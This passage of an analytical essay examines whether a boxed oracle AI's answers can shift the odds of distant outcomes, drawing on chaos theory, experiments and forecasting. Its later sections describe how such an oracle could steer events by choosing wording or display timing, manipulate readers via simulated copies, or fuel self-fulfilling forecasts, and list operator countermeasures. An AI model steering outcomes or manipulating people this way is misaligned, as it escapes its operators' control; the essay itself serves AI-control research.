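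Loewer and Park also disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. Loewer suggests fixing the background only in broad terms, such as temperature and pressure. Park objects with the case of a tornado on a planet so distant that no influence from a butterfly's flap on Earth could have reached it. A tornado there is improbable given only a broad description of that planet's weather, so Loewer's method implies that it probably would not have happened if the butterfly had kept still. Fixing the exact background avoids this absurd result. That is a good reason to prefer Park's method for questions about what would have happened, but the hurricane's odds months later are the same with either kind of background.

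The flap does not cause the tornado under theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, but it does under some versions of David Lewis's theory, which relies on counterfactual dependence. Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap is a cause, because the word "cause" combines two ideas that nearly always go together in everyday life but do not in this case. People need the concept of a cause to control things, and nobody can use a butterfly to control a tornado.

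Park builds on the work of Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), who argue in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* that our causal concepts rely on certain features of the world and are unreliable where those features are missing. In *Chaos and cause*, Van Aken instead argues that the answer depends on whether one takes the perspective of physics or of human agency. The choice between these views matters little to the dispute about the oracle, because Christiano granted from the start that his sneeze might be causally connected to the hurricane, and his claim about the hurricane's probability doesn't require him to take that back.

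### Is it ever possible to know that an act is for the best?

The same puzzle appears in ethics. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Almost everything we do has effects that continue far beyond what we can foresee, partly because small changes in people's lives affect which children are born. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany whose decision to spare a pregnant woman leads, many generations later, to Hitler's birth. He argued that if unforeseeable consequences like these far outweigh the foreseeable ones, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

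Suppose that pulling a child out of a pond in April saves one life and also disturbs the air. Suppose too that a hurricane strikes Florida in 2 per cent of seasons and kills 1,000 people each time. The rescue then causes a hurricane in just under 2 per cent of cases and prevents one equally often. Counting increases and decreases alike, it changes the number of hurricane deaths by an average of about 39, compared with the one life that it certainly saves.

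Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such cases need not trouble us when we decide what to do. For every unforeseen way the rescue might lead to disaster, there is an equally plausible way leaving the child might lead to the same disaster. The unknown effects therefore cancel in the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the expected number of hurricane deaths is 20 either way, so the rescue is better by one life. Greaves accepted that we still can't know which act will turn out better.

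Lenman anticipated this kind of reply and doubted that ignorance could justify treating the possibilities as equally likely. Philosophers have long distrusted that principle because it gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Chaos offers firmer support in the hurricane case because mixing brings the odds together from almost any starting distribution, so nobody has to assume that ignorance makes two outcomes equally likely. This answers Lenman's doubt for the weather, but it doesn't show that every unforeseen effect on human history cancels in the same way.

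Greaves herself limited the reply to cases where the unknown effects are symmetrical. A charity that saves children's lives may also affect the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel. An oracle's "YES" can raise both kinds of uncertainty, since the air that the reader disturbs doesn't tend to favour one outcome over another, but what the reader does with the information may well do so.

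## Which answers do change the odds of distant outcomes?

An answer can still change the odds of an outcome that comes before chaos has had time to even them out, or of one that depends on something chaos doesn't scramble. Some processes also preserve the effects of their early accidents for years. Most importantly for an oracle, an answer can change the odds because people act on what it means.

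### Outcomes that come too soon

The doubling map, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, shows why timing matters. Suppose the map starts near 0.3 after a "NO" and near 0.7 after a "YES", and an observer knows the starting number to within about a millionth (2⁻²⁰). After 10 steps, the observer's interval of possible numbers is about a thousandth wide. It lies just above 0.2 after a "NO" and just above 0.8 after a "YES", so the answer determines whether the number is below one half. After 20 steps, the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 in both cases, so knowing the answer no longer helps the observer predict the number.

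To change the odds much, a fast effect must also be large compared with the observer's uncertainty. In this example the answer moves the starting number by 0.4, which is far more than that uncertainty. The earlier nudge of a trillionth hardly shifted the odds at any step. Similarly, a sneeze shifts the odds that a candle on the desk goes out because it moves the air there much more than the room's unknown draughts do. By the time the sneeze's effects reach a storm, the effects of those draughts have had just as long to grow.

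An answer can affect a distant outcome soon enough only if its influence travels fast. Air takes days to carry a disturbance to Florida, but a telephone signal gets there in less than a second. If "YES" prompts the reader to call a broker in Tokyo and sell some shares, the sale goes through within minutes, which leaves very little time for other events to obscure the connection. Unlike the sneeze's effect, this one depends on what the answer means.

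### Quantities that chaos leaves alone

Some quantities stay the same however thoroughly a system mixes. In a sealed, perfectly insulated flask of gas, collisions soon erase every practical trace of how the molecules were arranged, but they can't change the total energy. If someone warms the gas before sealing the flask, it stays warmer permanently. The gas mixes only among states with the same energy, so two flasks with different energies settle into different long-run distributions. The angle of a coin's wobble, which gives the starting side its small advantage, is also conserved.

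We can add such a quantity to the doubling map by attaching a switch that the map never moves. Suppose a number below 0.02 stands for a hurricane when the switch is down, and a number below 0.04 does when it is up. After 20 steps, knowing roughly where the number started no longer helps us predict it, but the probability of a hurricane is still 2 per cent with the switch down and 4 per cent with it up, and this difference remains however many more steps follow.

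Outside a sealed flask, few quantities are exactly conserved, but many change slowly. Suppose the switch now has a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step. Someone who knows its starting position can still make a better than even guess about its present one, though the advantage shrinks. Once the number itself is fully mixed, the gap between the two hurricane probabilities after t steps is

2 × (1 − 2 × 0.01)ᵗ percentage points

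The parity formula applies here too, because the switch is back in its starting position whenever it has flipped an even number of times. The gap is about 0.9 points after 40 steps and 0.04 points after 200. Slow change greatly delays the convergence of the odds but doesn't prevent it.

Much of the carbon dioxide that a coal plant emits stays in the air for centuries and helps warm the sea. If an oracle's answer persuades a government to cancel a coal plant, it therefore slightly changes the odds of strong hurricanes for a long time. But quantities that change slowly, such as the sea's temperature, don't amplify small changes, so the answer has to affect what a lot of people or machines do.

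### Accidents that last

Early chance events can also have a lasting effect on a process. Pólya's urn, for example, starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls varies a lot at first, then settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the share of red is two thirds. The next draw raises the share to three quarters with probability ⅔ and lowers it to one half with probability ⅓. On average, that gives

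⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅔

The same is true of every later draw, so the expected share stays at two thirds for ever. The chance that red ends up with more than half of the urn is 75 per cent after a red first draw and 25 per cent after a blue one.

Later accidents matter much less. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, an extra red ball raises red's chance of ending up ahead from 50 per cent to 51.3 per cent.

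But an oracle's answer can cause a lasting accident without changing the odds. Suppose the answer makes the person at the urn sneeze just before the first draw and pick a different ball. The sneeze permanently changes what happens to this urn, but it is as likely to turn a red draw into a blue one as the reverse, so red's chance of ending up ahead is still one half. To change that chance, the answer would have to favour one colour, for example by telling the person to look for a red ball.

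### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Popularity may work rather like the urn, because people tend to choose what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. Over about five months, 14,341 people visited the site, most of them from another website popular with American teenagers. They could listen to any of 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

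The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In both, they put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Participants in a world could also see how many times its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds were like eight reruns of the same history.

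For each song, Salganik and colleagues measured how much its share of downloads differed between worlds. They also compared random halves of the independent group, because some difference would arise by luck even if people ignored each other. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. The popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid.

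The songs' own appeal still mattered. The songs most popular in the independent group never did very badly, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The differences between worlds stayed fairly steady as more people took part. They would have shrunk if later visitors had been correcting early accidents.

We can't tell from the experiment how much a single download mattered, because nobody changed one download and held everything else fixed. The worlds contained different people, who made different choices throughout. One early download could plausibly have mattered a good deal, because each world recorded only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, spread over 48 songs.

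The experiment also doesn't show whether an early push would change a song's odds. The eight worlds ran under the same rules, so their outcomes are eight draws from one distribution, and their spread shows only that this distribution is wide. Each experiment ended within three months, too soon to tell whether the best songs would eventually have caught up in every world.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment in a similar market with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' popularity so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Because the researchers knew which way they were pushing each song, this is much better evidence that early information can shift the odds. But the reversal did not take hold across the whole market, which suggests that even a strong push has limits.

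### Bullets that hit and bullets that miss

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses assassination attempts as a partial substitute for rerunning political history. Once an assassin has fired or a bomb has gone off, whether the leader dies often depends on luck. In 1976, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. In 1939, a bomb that would probably have killed Hitler exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after he left. Bad weather had kept him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to leave in time to catch a train.

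In the 2007 working paper on the same study, Jones and Olken list 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the assassin actually used the weapon. Before the attack, countries whose leader died and countries whose leader survived were about equally likely to be democracies or to be at war, and their leaders were of similar age and had been in office for a similar time. Of eight such measures, only population size clearly differed. This similarity supports treating the leader's death or survival as a matter of chance.

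When an autocrat died, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy by the following year than when an autocrat survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years and much smaller after twenty, but changes of leader in the second decade were still more likely to follow the country's legal procedures. The death of a democratic leader made no measurable difference to a country's institutions.

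The results for war were less consistent. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weak evidence that it shortened large wars. It appeared to have no effect on whether new wars started.

This is stronger evidence than Music Lab about the effect of a single accident. A difference of a few centimetres in a bullet's path can shift the odds of a country's political future for at least ten years. But the figures are averages over many countries and periods, so they don't show what would have happened in any particular case.

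The picture changes if we ask about an attempt whose result nobody yet knows. About three quarters of attempts fail, and failures seem to have small effects in the opposite direction, perhaps because a frightened autocrat tightens control. Jones and Olken estimate that a success moves a country 6 to 7 points towards democracy and that a failure moves it about 2 points away. Taking 6.5 points for a success, the expected change is

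0.25 × 6.5 − 0.75 × 2 ≈ 0.1 points

For autocracies alone, the estimated gain is about 3 points on one of their measures and almost zero on the other. They consider these estimates more speculative than the main comparison because assassins don't choose when to strike at random. For example, attempts are more than twice as common in wartime, when a country's institutions may be about to change anyway.

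A sneeze that changed the wind on the day someone shot at a country's leader could decide whether the country becomes a democracy, without changing the odds that it will. But if a guard asks an oracle whether the hall is unsafe and it answers "YES", the guard will probably move the leader elsewhere. That makes the leader's death less likely, which changes the odds of what institutions the country will have for years afterward.

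The study doesn't settle whether such shifts are permanent, or whether a bullet hitting or missing would still affect a country's odds of democracy a century later. One measure of democracy suggests that the effect of a death mostly fades within twenty years, while the other shows it continuing.

### Answers that work through their meaning

wedrifid's replacement for the sneeze was an answer whose consequences an oracle could foresee. The question is still whether a certain Turing machine halts. But whoever specified this machine designed it so that if it halts, a certain theorem is true, and it does halt. The researchers don't yet realise that the theorem will lead to a better understanding of a detail of applied physics, which in turn will lead to a new way of producing energy. From what it knows about psychology and economics, the oracle concludes that the technology will take the world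 in one of three very different directions. Refusing to answer might be even worse, since a refusal would reveal that the answer is important. The oracle's instructions are to change as little as possible, and wedrifid ends the story with "BOOM!"

Some invented numbers show how the answer shifts the odds. Suppose that after a "YES" there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody makes use of the theorem within ten years, and that without the oracle the chance is 20 per cent, because another mathematician might prove it. Suppose also that using the theorem leads to the new physics half of the time, and that the new physics leads to the energy technology a quarter of the time. The probability of the technology is then

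- 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 per cent with the answer
- 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent without it

Many accidents could interfere. A physicist might fall ill, or a funding committee might reject the crucial project. This is why the later steps have probabilities of only a half and a quarter. Such accidents make the answer's effect smaller, but they don't reverse it.

Averaging over these accidents cancels the sneeze's effect but not the answer's, because the answer often makes no difference to whether the technology appears and sometimes brings it about, but hardly ever prevents it. The answer acts more like a vote in an election, or even a single trigger, than like one input to a parity function.

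Human reactions tend to push in one direction partly because reading removes small differences instead of amplifying them. A slightly brighter screen changes the light reaching the reader's eyes, but the reader sees the same word. If the reader repeats it to a colleague over a noisy telephone line, the colleague hears the same word too. A theorem can be copied from a screen to a notebook to a journal and still be the same theorem a century later. By then, the effects of the reader's sneeze can't be separated from those of everything else that disturbed the air.

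People also pursue goals. Someone who learns that a theorem is true and sees a use for it will usually try again if an accident spoils the first attempt, but no similar process restores a hurricane that a sneeze has prevented. For the same reason, predicting how people will react to an answer takes much less information than predicting a sneeze's effect on a storm. An oracle needs only ordinary knowledge of physicists to predict that they will use a helpful theorem.

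Yudkowsky said he would have chosen an answer that predictably causes a researcher to break off a relationship, and then the oracle "moves heaven and Earth" to get the couple back together. He preferred this example because the break-up looks less like something the oracle was meant to cause. Anyone who asks about a theorem presumably hopes the answer will be useful, whereas a break-up is not the purpose of asking about Turing machines.

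Suppose the researcher has promised to give up a project and move abroad with their partner if the machine never halts. If the oracle answers "YES", the project goes on, and the chance that the couple separates this year rises from 10 to 60 per cent. We can explain this rise without knowing anything about the air in the room.

The separation then affects where two people live, whom they meet and which children are born. As with the sneeze, most of these consequences change which events happen but leave the odds much the same. The chance of a hurricane over Florida ten years later, for example, hardly changes. An answer can therefore greatly shift the odds of one outcome without shifting the odds of everything that follows from it.

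If the theorem leads to a technology that replaces coal, there will be less carbon dioxide in the air, and the sea, whose warmth fuels hurricanes, will be cooler than it would otherwise be. In that case a one-word answer would change the odds of a hurricane over Florida several decades later, through its effect on the climate rather than through chaos.

Yudkowsky argued that one predictable case is enough to defeat the hope that every answer will be like an input to a parity. He was right, but the two examples don't show how common such cases are. Most Turing machines prove nothing that anybody cares about, and wedrifid had to build this one around an important theorem. But people rarely ask about random machines. They ask questions because they want to use the answers, so answers that matter are probably much more common than the examples suggest. This doesn't contradict Christiano's claim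 about chaos, since he accepted that reading the answer could greatly affect the world.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle's prediction can affect whether it comes true. Writing about oracles on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, and the reverse happens if it predicts a fall. They also mention two online betting markets on whether a particular person would find a partner. A high probability makes the person seem desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so the forecast may influence who gets in touch.

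Let q be the probability that an oracle announces for some event, and let f(q) be the event's actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

f(q) = q

A value of q that satisfies this is called a fixed point, and there may be more than one. Suppose savers ask an oracle how likely their bank is to fail this month. If the answer is 5 per cent, they leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the answer is 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their savings, which raises the chance of failure to 90 per cent, so either forecast would be accurate.

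The same thing can happen with a one-word answer. If the savers ask whether the bank will fail and the oracle says "NO", it is right 95 per cent of the time. If it says "YES", it is right 90 per cent of the time. The choice of word changes the bank's probability of failure by 85 percentage points, yet an inspector who checked only the oracle's accuracy would be satisfied either way. (A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers off the road, but it still changes the odds.)

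Rubi and Johannes recommend a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own forecast when it chooses what to say. Such an oracle has only one correct forecast. Armstrong had proposed a related design, the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its designers hide a small, randomly chosen share of its answers until the events are over, and train it only on those cases. If asked whether an otherwise sound bank will fail, it would say "NO", because the bank would probably survive without a panic.

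Hiding the forecast can fail, though, because people may reword the question and read the new answer, which then influences the event. A second oracle causes a similar problem. In an example by Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each forecast is made on the assumption that it will be hidden but that people will see the other oracle's, so the two may converge on a self-fulfilling forecast. Rubi and Johannes conclude that nobody yet knows how to train an oracle to ignore its effects completely.

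Even a perfectly consequence-blind oracle would influence the world. It has no reason to choose a forecast for the effects it would have, but savers who read "NO" still leave their money in the bank. If they would otherwise have been nervous, the answer has lowered the odds of a panic, even though nobody intended it.

### How far do words move people?

These examples assume that people react to words in a consistent direction. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to hear different things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI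 about something unrelated to politics.

In the first two experiments, AI systems moved the average rating about 14 points further than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by about 8 points. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

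The participants differed in mood, upbringing and many other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. If words affected opinions as unpredictably as a sneeze affects the weather, the conversations would have moved about as many people away from the proposal as towards it, and the average opinions would have stayed close together.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence.

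These conversations were far longer than a boxed oracle's "YES". In the first experiment, they typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to about 55 words per reply, its effect fell by about 4 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and the limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. By this measure, a one-word answer should persuade very few people.

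A short answer can rely on trust instead. Savers who ask a respected oracle about their bank have already decided that the question matters and that they will believe the answer, so the oracle doesn't need to persuade them. The persuasion experiments therefore support the claim that words shift behaviour on average, but we can't use them to estimate how much a single trusted word would shift it.

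They also show how quickly such shifts can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, typically ten months after the conversation. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about giving. An election held the day after the conversations would therefore reflect much more of the change in opinion than one held ten months later, and the winner would stay in office long after the voters had changed their minds back.

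## Could an oracle choose its words to steer a chaotic system?

Christiano allowed an exception to his claim about the hurricane. In his model, the hurricane strikes if an odd number of a million events happen, and he wrote that "you have to exert a very special influence" to move its probability away from 50 per cent. Such an influence has to depend on the other events. If one of the events is a person's sneeze, the probability stays at 50 per cent whether the person always sneezes or never does. But a person who counts the other events and sneezes only if the count is even gets a hurricane every time.

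The earlier coin toss works similarly. The coin landed heads in 500 of the 1,000 versions of the day, with or without the sneeze. A woman who knew in advance how it would land in each case, and sneezed only when that helped, would get heads in 750. Sneezing still doesn't favour heads, so her advantage comes entirely from knowing when to sneeze.

An oracle that picks its answers to steer the weather has preferences about the weather, which its designers presumably didn't intend. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued that a system that deliberately makes things happen is an agent that acts by answering questions. Suppose the designers have built such an agent by mistake.

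### Picking the best of many futures

A simple model shows how much such an oracle could gain. Suppose it can give any of K answers, and each would disturb the air differently, so that next season's weather is a separate random draw for each answer. Suppose also that the oracle foresees every draw. If it wants an event that has probability p in each draw, it fails only if the event is missing from all K of them. Its chance of success is therefore

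1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Possible answers | Event with a 5% chance | Event with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.2% |
| 32 | 81% | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 64% |

Preventing a rare event is much easier than causing one. If the oracle can choose between two answers, an event with a 5 per cent chance is unavoidable only when it would follow both, which happens once in 400 cases.

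Even a short message can be worded in many ways. A sentence with five places where the oracle can pick either of two synonyms has 32 versions, and one with 32 such places has more than four billion. If the oracle could foresee the outcome of every version, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a particular event, it could find a version that did so about 99 per cent of the time.

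The oracle couldn't bring about an event that never occurs in any draw. In a note on chaos, the physicist Hammett points out that butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July. They might make it rain on six days that month instead of seven.

An oracle with no foresight gains nothing from having more answers to choose from, because the event has the same 5 per cent chance after each one. Partial foresight helps only as far as the oracle's forecasts differ between answers. If its best estimates all lie between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent, choosing the answer with the highest estimate gives it at most a 5.1 per cent chance. In the parity model, the difference between forecasts shrinks exponentially as the number of imperfectly known events grows.

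The model also assumes that the oracle is free to choose its answer. If the oracle must answer truthfully and the Turing machine halts, the oracle can't say "NO", so it can vary only the wording and the timing. In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky listed the timing of the display among the details an AI could use to serve its other goals. An oracle that may answer at any millisecond within a minute has 60,000 moments to choose from, even if the only word it can show is "YES".

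Operators can remove most of this freedom by fixing the format and showing every answer at a set time. They could also add a short random delay after the oracle has committed to an answer. If the oracle couldn't predict the delay, it couldn't predict exactly how the reader would move or what weather would follow, so it couldn't select a storm even if it were free to choose between "YES" and "NO". It could still influence people through the meaning of its answer, which the delay wouldn't change.

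### What the oracle would have to know about the air

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejects a story much like this one in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). In its version, a boxed AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments "ridiculous" because some step in the chain will always depend on a chaotic process that no intelligence could predict.

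A game of pinball quickly becomes unpredictable. In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. Even if a player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times larger, or about 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to decide whether the ball hits the next bumper. Placing the ball more precisely wouldn't help for long, because the ball is also subject to quantum uncertainty.

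Air is far less predictable than a pinball. Berry's calculation about the electron at the edge of the observable universe shows why, and Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, works through a version of it. A molecule in the air travels about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions and has a radius of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. If its direction is off by a small angle, it strikes the next molecule slightly off the expected spot, and it then bounces away with an error larger by roughly the ratio of those two lengths. The error in its direction therefore grows about a thousandfold with each collision:

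error after M collisions ≈ 1,000ᴹ × initial error

Palmer applies this to a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy that moves its wing by a centimetre. The resulting change in gravity alters the direction of a molecule on Earth by about 10⁻⁹⁰ of a radian. Thirty collisions multiply this by 10⁹⁰, after which the molecule could be going anywhere. For the distant electron, Palmer estimates about 50 collisions, close to Berry's 56. Givental (2026) estimates in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics* that there are about five billion collisions a second, so 50 or 56 collisions would take about a hundred-millionth of a second.

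(Readers may know this example from billiards. Callahan (2007), in *The billiard ball example*, quotes a popular retelling in which the electron affects the fifty-sixth impact of a billiard ball. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, Berry found that a player has to allow for the gravity of people around the table after six or seven collisions.)

Givental's argument holds even if the oracle has measured the electron too, because it relies only on the gas itself. Even if each collision multiplied an error only tenfold, an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres would grow to the size of a molecule in about 25 collisions. Many physicists doubt that distances smaller than this mean anything, so on this view there is no more exact position for the oracle to measure. Ordinary quantum uncertainty is less speculative and far larger, so it would grow to the size of a molecule in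 even fewer collisions.

Palmer adds that a supercomputer trying to follow a molecule through 100 collisions would disturb it with the gravity of the electrons moving in its own chips, so the program would have to include a model of itself running. The same is true of an oracle, whose circuits also warm the air outside its box.

But the oracle has to predict a hurricane, not a molecule, so these calculations matter only if molecular noise reaches the weather before the answer's effect does, or soon after. Palmer thinks the noise takes a couple of weeks to get there. If it spreads as fast as it does in the shell model, the oracle could not use its answer to select a storm several weeks ahead. The noise would have to spread much more slowly for the answer to affect the weather weeks before the noise does. During those weeks, the storm would be predictable in principle.

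The oracle would still need an enormous amount of information to use that head start. Its answer works by changing the reader's movements, so the oracle must know about every other disturbance of that size or larger that could reach the storm. Eight billion people, at about 15 breaths a minute, take some two billion breaths every second. If the oracle misses one breath a little weaker than the sneeze, and differences double daily, its forecast goes wrong only a day or two after the sneeze takes effect. The oracle must also foresee disturbances that happen after it answers. For a hurricane five months away, these include the coughs, lorries and flocks of birds of the next several months, many of which depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

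### What it would have to know about the reader

The oracle's answer has to affect a person before it can disturb the air. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) surveys the evidence for chaos in the brain, from single cells upwards, and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at nearly every scale.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from small groups of cells. In one network of guinea pig neurons, an observer's uncertainty doubles about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Recordings from the whole human brain during an epileptic seizure show a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error that doubled every 0.4 seconds would grow more than 30-million-fold in ten seconds if nothing stopped it. Researchers still disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

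AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. The oracle then couldn't choose its answer by trying every possible one on a copy of the reader and picking the one with the best result. This conclusion seems right to me for the sneeze, because the oracle would have to predict the force and timing of a reflex closely enough to work out what the air does next, and even part of a second of chaos in the brain could ruin that prediction.

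The argument from chaos is much less convincing as a limit on manipulation. AI Impacts says that this kind of persuasion is impossible if nobody can emulate a brain, but the oracle doesn't need an exact copy of the reader's brain. It could run an imperfect copy a thousand times with each possible answer and choose the answer that most often gets the reaction it wants. AI Impacts accepts that such statistical predictions may be possible, but warns that the statistics themselves might shift chaotically.

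Its own survey also includes a case where a familiar signal removes chaos. A rabbit's smell-processing neurons normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell. If reading a familiar word works at all like this, the oracle could be sure that the reader will recognise "YES" but unable to predict how the reader's hand will move afterwards.

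*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply to AI Impacts, accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that a superintelligence could still outsmart people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* noted that control usually means avoiding situations that require predicting the unpredictable. Good pinball players, for example, keep the ball away from the bumpers. Similarly, an oracle that wanted Florida evacuated could say that a hurricane was coming instead of causing one.

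AI Impacts' argument still refutes the story about the tone of voice, because that story depends on predicting a long chain of accidents. But these replies show that the argument refutes only this kind of plan, which a capable system would have little reason to choose.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Chaos can make a system easier to control as well as harder to predict, because a tiny push eventually has a large effect. A chaotic system usually has a great many cycles that it could in principle repeat forever, but all of them are unstable, so if the system is slightly off a cycle, it drifts further away. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can keep the system on whichever of these cycles the operator prefers. The operator doesn't need the system's equations, because past measurements show how it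 responds.

According to lecture notes from Caltech, the operator first waits for the system to come close to the desired cycle by chance, or steers it there, and then keeps it there with small corrections. The wait can be long, and Ott and colleagues considered both the wait and noise important practical issues. Within a year, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will.

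The doubling map shows how the corrections work. One of its cycles alternates between ⅓ and ⅔. If the number is off by a small amount e, the next step doubles the error to 2e. Suppose a controller measures the number at each step to within 0.001, and after the doubling subtracts twice the error it measured. The true error cancels, and only the measurement error is left:

new error = 2e − 2(e + m) = −2m

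Here m is the measurement error. It is at most 0.001 in either direction, so the number stays within 0.002 of the cycle as long as the controller keeps working. No correction is larger than 0.006.

If the controller makes one correction and then stops, the remaining error of up to 0.002 doubles at every step. After eight more steps the error can exceed one half, so the controller can no longer predict where the number is. Measurements accurate enough to hold the number in place indefinitely with repeated corrections are therefore useful for only about eight steps when the controller can act just once.

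A single nudge can still work if the controller knows enough. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes a method called targeting, in which a small, carefully chosen change quickly sends a chaotic system to a chosen state, even with slight noise or errors in the model. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to do this. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting took about 10 units of time to reach a state that the system would normally take about 10 billion units to approach.

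This is the closest control theory comes to an oracle that gives one answer. In the doubling map, nudges spread over a range of about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) can send the number anywhere between 0 and 1 in 20 steps. If a final number below 0.02 represents a hurricane, one in fifty of those nudges causes one. To pick such a nudge, the controller must know the starting number to within about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and nothing else may disturb the number by that much on the way. Steering the result 40 steps ahead requires about a million times more precision.

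Targeting also becomes harder with more variables. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended it from systems with one or two variables to a mechanical system with four, but a weather model has many millions.

### Simulated weather control

Some researchers hope to use the same sensitivity to prevent disasters. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) reports that Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft, and that Japan's Moonshot programme now funds research into making heavy rain less intense by 2050. In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested using the atmosphere's chaos, so that small disturbances in the right places would grow into much larger changes.

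Early simulations of this idea gave the controller an unrealistic advantage. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticises experiments in which researchers ran a weather model once without intervention, treated that run as the truth and compared it with a controlled run. Some runs extended further ahead than anyone can forecast real weather. In effect, the researchers knew exactly what the weather would have done, as the oracle does in the model with K draws.

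In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun proposed a fairer test, the control simulation experiment. One simulation, the "nature run", stands in for the real weather. The controller gets only imperfect measurements of it, which it uses to correct a group of slightly different forecasts. It then extends the forecasts further ahead. If some end badly and others don't, the difference between them suggests a small nudge that might lead to a better result. The controller applies the nudge to the nature run, takes new measurements and repeats the process.

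They tried this on Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, which has only three variables and an attractor that looks like the two wings of a butterfly. Left alone, the state circles in one wing for a while and then switches to the other at times that are hard to predict. They wanted to keep it in one wing.

In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, Sawada (2024) repeated the test from the same starting point and compared Miyoshi and Sun's method with a new one that computes the nudge directly from the group of forecasts. Miyoshi and Sun's method worked in his tests only when he artificially kept the forecasts spread out, probably because it needs examples of both switching and staying. The new method didn't need this. But both methods depend on fresh measurements, and both keep correcting the system as it runs.

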